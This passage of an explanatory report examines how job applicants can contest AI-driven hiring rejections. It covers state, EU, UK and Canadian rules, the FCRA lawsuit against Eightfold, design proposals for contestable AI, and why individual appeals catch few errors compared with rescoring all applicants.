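| California: privacy rules on automated decisions | Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027 | Notice, information about the logic and the result, sometimes an opt-out | Employers can often avoid the opt-out in hiring |
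| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | A description of the tool's role, correction of facts, human review | No correction of scores, and no private lawsuits under the act |
| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | In force since 2019 | Notice, an explanation, information about ways to challenge the decision | Covers only federal agencies |

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, so an employer could not avoid it by having a recruiter approve each rejection. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the sections that define and regulate high-risk systems. Article 86 is in another chapter, but it depends on those definitions, so an applicant probably can't use it until the definitions take effect.

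The United Kingdom used to have the same Article 22 as the EU. Its 2025 act lets organisations automate most significant decisions without relying on a contract, consent or a specific law, although stricter rules remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. People keep the right to have a human intervene. A British employer is therefore freer to use a model like the one that rejected Ana, but she could still challenge the result.

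California's rules apply to larger businesses and to technology that replaces human decision-making. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) summarises the main duty as offering an opt-out or documenting why an exception applies. One exception covers a tool that an employer uses only to assess whether applicants can do the job, if the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Ana would be entitled to information about the decision, but perhaps not to a human reviewer. An employer that relies on this exception is claiming that its tool works, so an applicant or regulator could reasonably ask to see the validity tests.

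Colorado's law covers more of Ana's steps than California's does. It applies even when a person made the decision, if a tool materially influenced it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* explains that the employer must describe the tool's role in plain language within 30 days of an adverse outcome. The applicant can then ask for their personal data, correct factual errors and request human review. Employers have 30 days to answer these requests, according to the Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation*. Ana might therefore wait 60 days, and someone else could have started the job by then.

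The right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026) points out. Ana could correct the missing dates, but if the model had read the dates correctly and still scored her experience too low, only human review would help.

According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*, that review requires a trained person who has the authority to override the decision, considers the primary evidence, understands the tool's limits and does not simply default to its output. A reviewer who met this demanding standard would probably have caught Ana's missing dates. However, employers owe the review only where it is commercially reasonable. A company that adopted a cheap model to avoid reading 2,000 CVs might argue that reading hundreds on appeal is unreasonable.

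Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the act, and a company may get 60 days to fix a violation first, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The details of the law may change. The state published draft rules in August 2026, and Epstein Becker Green reports that Elon Musk's company xAI can renew its lawsuit against Colorado's AI legislation once the rules are final.

Canada's directive requires federal agencies to rate the impact of each automated system on a four-level scale. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. Agencies must also tell people how they can challenge a result, but the directive relies on existing appeal procedures. The directive does not cover private employers. A Quebec privacy law gives people the right to put their case to someone who can review a private company's automated decision.

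### Is an applicant's score a credit report?

The United States has no general federal right to contest an automated decision. But the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), passed in 1970, gives people extensive rights over reports that outside companies compile about them, including reports for employers. If it covers AI scores, an applicant has a right to:

- a separate notice, and the chance to refuse permission, before the employer obtains the report
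- a copy of the report, before the employer rejects them because of it
- the information the reporting company holds, including its sources
- an investigation of anything they say is wrong or incomplete, and a correction if they are right

Kistler and another applicant, Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold in January 2026, arguing that its scores are consumer reports. They have to prove only that Eightfold produced them without following these rules, not that the scores are biased or wrong. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026) puts damages under the FCRA at $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation. California's equivalent law sets a minimum of $10,000.

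Eightfold gives each applicant a Match Score from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5. According to the complaint, which cites an Eightfold engineer's description, a language model first compares the meaning of the job description with that of the applicant's profile. Other software then measures factors such as overlapping skills, career progression and similarity to successful employees. Finally, a model trained on tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes combines these factors into a prediction. The system is a specialised hiring product, not a chatbot that an employer has prompted to score CVs.

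The plaintiffs say that Eightfold adds information the applicant never supplied, from sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub, and infers the applicant's personality and likely career. They argue that this makes the company a consumer reporting agency, a business that assembles or evaluates information about people in order to supply reports to others.

Eightfold denies this. In April it argued that the FCRA does not apply to software that analyses information applicants provide for an employer's internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). In a July brief, summarised in MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), it said that it neither compiles dossiers from outside sources nor sells reports, and that the law does not cover "every party or software that touches consumer information".

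The source of the data may decide the case. If Eightfold scores only the CV that an applicant sent to the employer, it looks more like a supplier of office software than a credit bureau. If it adds outside information, a stranger may have told the employer something false about the applicant, which is the problem Congress was trying to solve in 1970.

It is less clear whether a company becomes a reporting agency by collecting people's data to train an algorithm that scores workers. In 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, advised that it could. That reading could cover many vendors that train their own hiring models, even if their tools use only the CV. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in 2025, but that did not change the law, which the court will have to interpret.

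No court has yet ruled on the plaintiffs' theory in this case. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on Eightfold's motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026, and Epstein Becker Green reported around the start of September that she had not decided it. If she lets the case continue, the plaintiffs will still have to prove what data Eightfold used.

The dispute might continue even if the case fails in federal court. Eightfold moved the case there from a California state court, and federal courts require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury. *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement* (Fliegel and Simons, 2026) describes an August ruling that people can bring FCRA claims in state court without showing such an injury, although California's appeal courts disagree on this point.

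The FCRA's dispute procedure is designed to correct factual errors, which many credit reports contain. In a 2013 Federal Trade Commission study of 1,001 people, one in five had an error on at least one report that a credit bureau corrected after they disputed it. The researchers helped participants look for errors, so many might not have found them alone. But if someone disputed a low Match Score, Eightfold could say that it accurately reported what its model predicted. A win for the plaintiffs would help Ana see her score and correct her dates, but it would not necessarily let her challenge the prediction itself.

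It would also do little to help people who apply to an employer that runs a small model on its own computers, because the law regulates reports from outside companies and this employer would be evaluating the applicants itself.

### Building a way to object into the system

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions in the United States. They classify existing dispute systems by whether the law sets detailed rules or broad standards, and by whether it guarantees only a procedure or also gives people a substantive right. A rule that employers must answer within 14 days is easy to enforce, but an employer can comply by sending an empty reply. A standard of "fair review" is harder to evade this way, but the employer initially decides what is fair.

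A purely procedural right would get Ana a hearing without setting a standard for judging her case. A substantive right might forbid employers to reject somebody for lacking a qualification they have. The second kind would help her more, but lawmakers would struggle to write a similar rule for a judgment like "good cultural fit".

Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, in *Contestable AI by Design* (2022), argue that developers should plan for objections from the start. They drew five system features and six development practices from a review of earlier research. The features include explanations, ways to request human review and tools that let outsiders examine the system. One of the cheapest measures for CV screening would be to show applicants the extracted text in the application form and ask them to correct it before the model scores them. Ana would have noticed the missing dates.

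Another proposal is to have a second model score rejected applications. Suppose it also finds 80% of suitable people and wrongly passes 10% of unsuitable ones. If its errors were unrelated to the first model's, it would pass 32 of the 40 suitable applicants rejected for Ana's vacancy and 162 of the 1,620 unsuitable ones, giving the recruiter 194 more CVs to read. But Kim and colleagues found that the errors of different language models are strongly related, so the second model would probably pass far fewer than 32 of the suitable applicants. If both models received the same scrambled text, the second would probably reject Ana too.

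A human reviewer can open the original CV and see the missing dates. The reviewer should form a view before seeing the score, because people tend to follow a model's recommendation, as Wilson and colleagues showed in an experiment with biased advice. The software only has to hide the score until the reviewer has made a decision.

Employers could also publish their tools' error rates. If Ana knew that the tool missed one suitable applicant in five, she would have a better reason to ask for a review, but this would not prove her case, because only 40 of the 1,660 rejected applicants (2.4%) were suitable. The error rates would be more useful to a regulator or a group of applicants trying to show that the employer should check all its rejections. Publishing how many people appeal and how many succeed would also help, although a low number of appeals could mean either that few people were wronged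 or that few knew how to complain.

### Why appeals miss most errors

Suppose the employer fills 25 vacancies like Ana's and receives 50,000 applications in total. The model rejects 41,500 of them, including 1,000 from suitable people. If 20 of those 1,000 people (2%) appeal and half of them succeed, the employer corrects ten decisions and leaves 990 wrong. Even a perfect reviewer could correct only 20, because the other 980 people did not appeal.

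Applicants who were properly rejected will appeal too. If 2% of them do, the employer gets another 810 appeals. Reading all 830 at five minutes each takes 69 hours, or about seven hours for each wrong decision corrected. If properly and wrongly rejected applicants appeal at the same rate, reading appeals is no better for finding errors than reading rejected CVs at random. Appeals are more efficient only if wrongly rejected people are more likely to make them, and for that they need enough information to recognise a mistake.

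Employers don't appear to publish appeal rates for automated hiring decisions. The best comparison may be US health insurance, where patients have an established right to appeal. The table applies 2023 figures from KFF, a health policy research organisation, to 1,000 wrong rejections.

| Type of decision | Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded at least partly | Decisions corrected out of 1,000 at those rates |
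|---|---|---|---|
| Invented hiring example | 2% | 50% | 10 |
| Prior approval for treatment in private Medicare plans | 11.7% | 81.7% | 96 |
| Claims under plans sold on HealthCare.gov | under 1% | 44% | 4 or fewer |

These figures don't measure AI errors, and people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the success rate is a poor guide to the denials that nobody challenged. But even at the highest rate in the table, more than 900 of the 1,000 rejections would stand. A rejected job applicant may also have less reason to persist than a patient who needs treatment, since applying elsewhere is usually easier than fighting the employer.

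An appeal can also fail because the error is in other people's scores. Suppose the employer interviews the top 100 applicants, and another applicant, Ben, ranks 112th with a correct score of 74 out of 100. The model scores polished machine-written summaries too high, and 30 of the people ahead of him would otherwise have scored below 74. Ben should have ranked 82nd and got an interview, but if he appeals, the reviewer will find that his score is correct and reject the appeal.

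To find the real problem, Ben would need to see the other applicants' scores and CVs, but privacy law gives him access only to his own data. The same applies to a university whose papers receive accurate scores while a rival's are scored too high. Authors in the REF can't check even their own papers' grades.

Granting an appeal is also harder when the number of places is fixed. The employer can add Ben to the 100 interviews without taking a place from anyone else. But if a funder has money for exactly 100 grants and has already announced the winners, it can correct a ranking only by finding more money or taking a grant away from somebody who did nothing wrong.

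### Correcting everyone at once

Upheld appeals are more useful if the employer looks for what they have in common. Suppose 20% of the 50,000 applicants used two-column CVs, and those CVs account for 600 of the 1,000 wrong rejections. About six of the ten successful appeals would involve a two-column CV. If layout were unrelated to the errors, the chance of six or more out of ten would be less than 1%, so the employer should check the extraction software even with so few appeals.

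After fixing the software, the employer could score everyone again from the original files. Of the 5,000 suitable applicants, 1,000 have two-column CVs. Suppose the model passed only 400 of those 1,000 when their text was scrambled but would pass 900 with the correct text. Scoring everyone again would then correct 500 wrong rejections, compared with ten through individual appeals, and would reach people who never knew anything had gone wrong.

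The re-run would also pass some unsuitable applicants who had been rejected before. With a false positive rate of 10%, there would be at most 900 of them, so recruiters would have at most 1,400 newly passed CVs to read. At five minutes each, this would take at most 117 hours, or about 14 minutes for each wrong rejection corrected, compared with seven hours through appeals. On the earlier assumptions about length, rescoring all 50,000 applications with Claude Haiku 5.5 would cost about $20. The employer would need to have kept the original CVs, the prompt and the old scores.

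A re-run can also help Ben, because it can lower the scores of the people ahead of him. But running the same model with the same prompt would mostly repeat its systematic errors, so the employer has to find their cause first. If applicants can't see the fault, such as a preference for machine-written summaries, the employer would need people to grade a random sample of applications. The remaining 500 wrong rejections in the example would need another remedy.

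The Australian government's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when appeals correct only individual cases. From 2015, the government used automated income averaging, a much simpler technique than a language model, to claim that it had overpaid welfare recipients. From 2017, tribunal members ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge those rulings, but it kept using the method on other people until it faced a test case in federal court in 2019. In 2020, it agreed to refund about 470,000 debts, worth A$721 million.

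In August 2020, after exams in England were cancelled because of the pandemic, the exam regulator's algorithm lowered about 39% of the A-level grades that teachers had recommended. Students protested, and within days the regulator gave each student the teacher's grade wherever it was higher. No appeals process could have dealt with so many students before university places were filled. The correction meant that more students qualified for their chosen course than some universities had expected, so the government lifted its limit on student numbers.

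Courts can also provide group remedies, though more slowly. Equifax, a US credit bureau, agreed in 2026 to pay $100 million over a coding error that produced inaccurate credit scores for three weeks in 2022, according to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*. People affected by the error could sue together, but a payment four years later doesn't give them the loan or interest rate they needed at the time.

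A group complaint also lets applicants share the cost of experts and compare individual results that mean little on their own. The EU's GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit to complain on their behalf. On 9 March 2027, a US court will hear Workday's request to split the age discrimination case into individual lawsuits (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). If the court grants the request, most of the 15,000 people would probably find a separate lawsuit too expensive.
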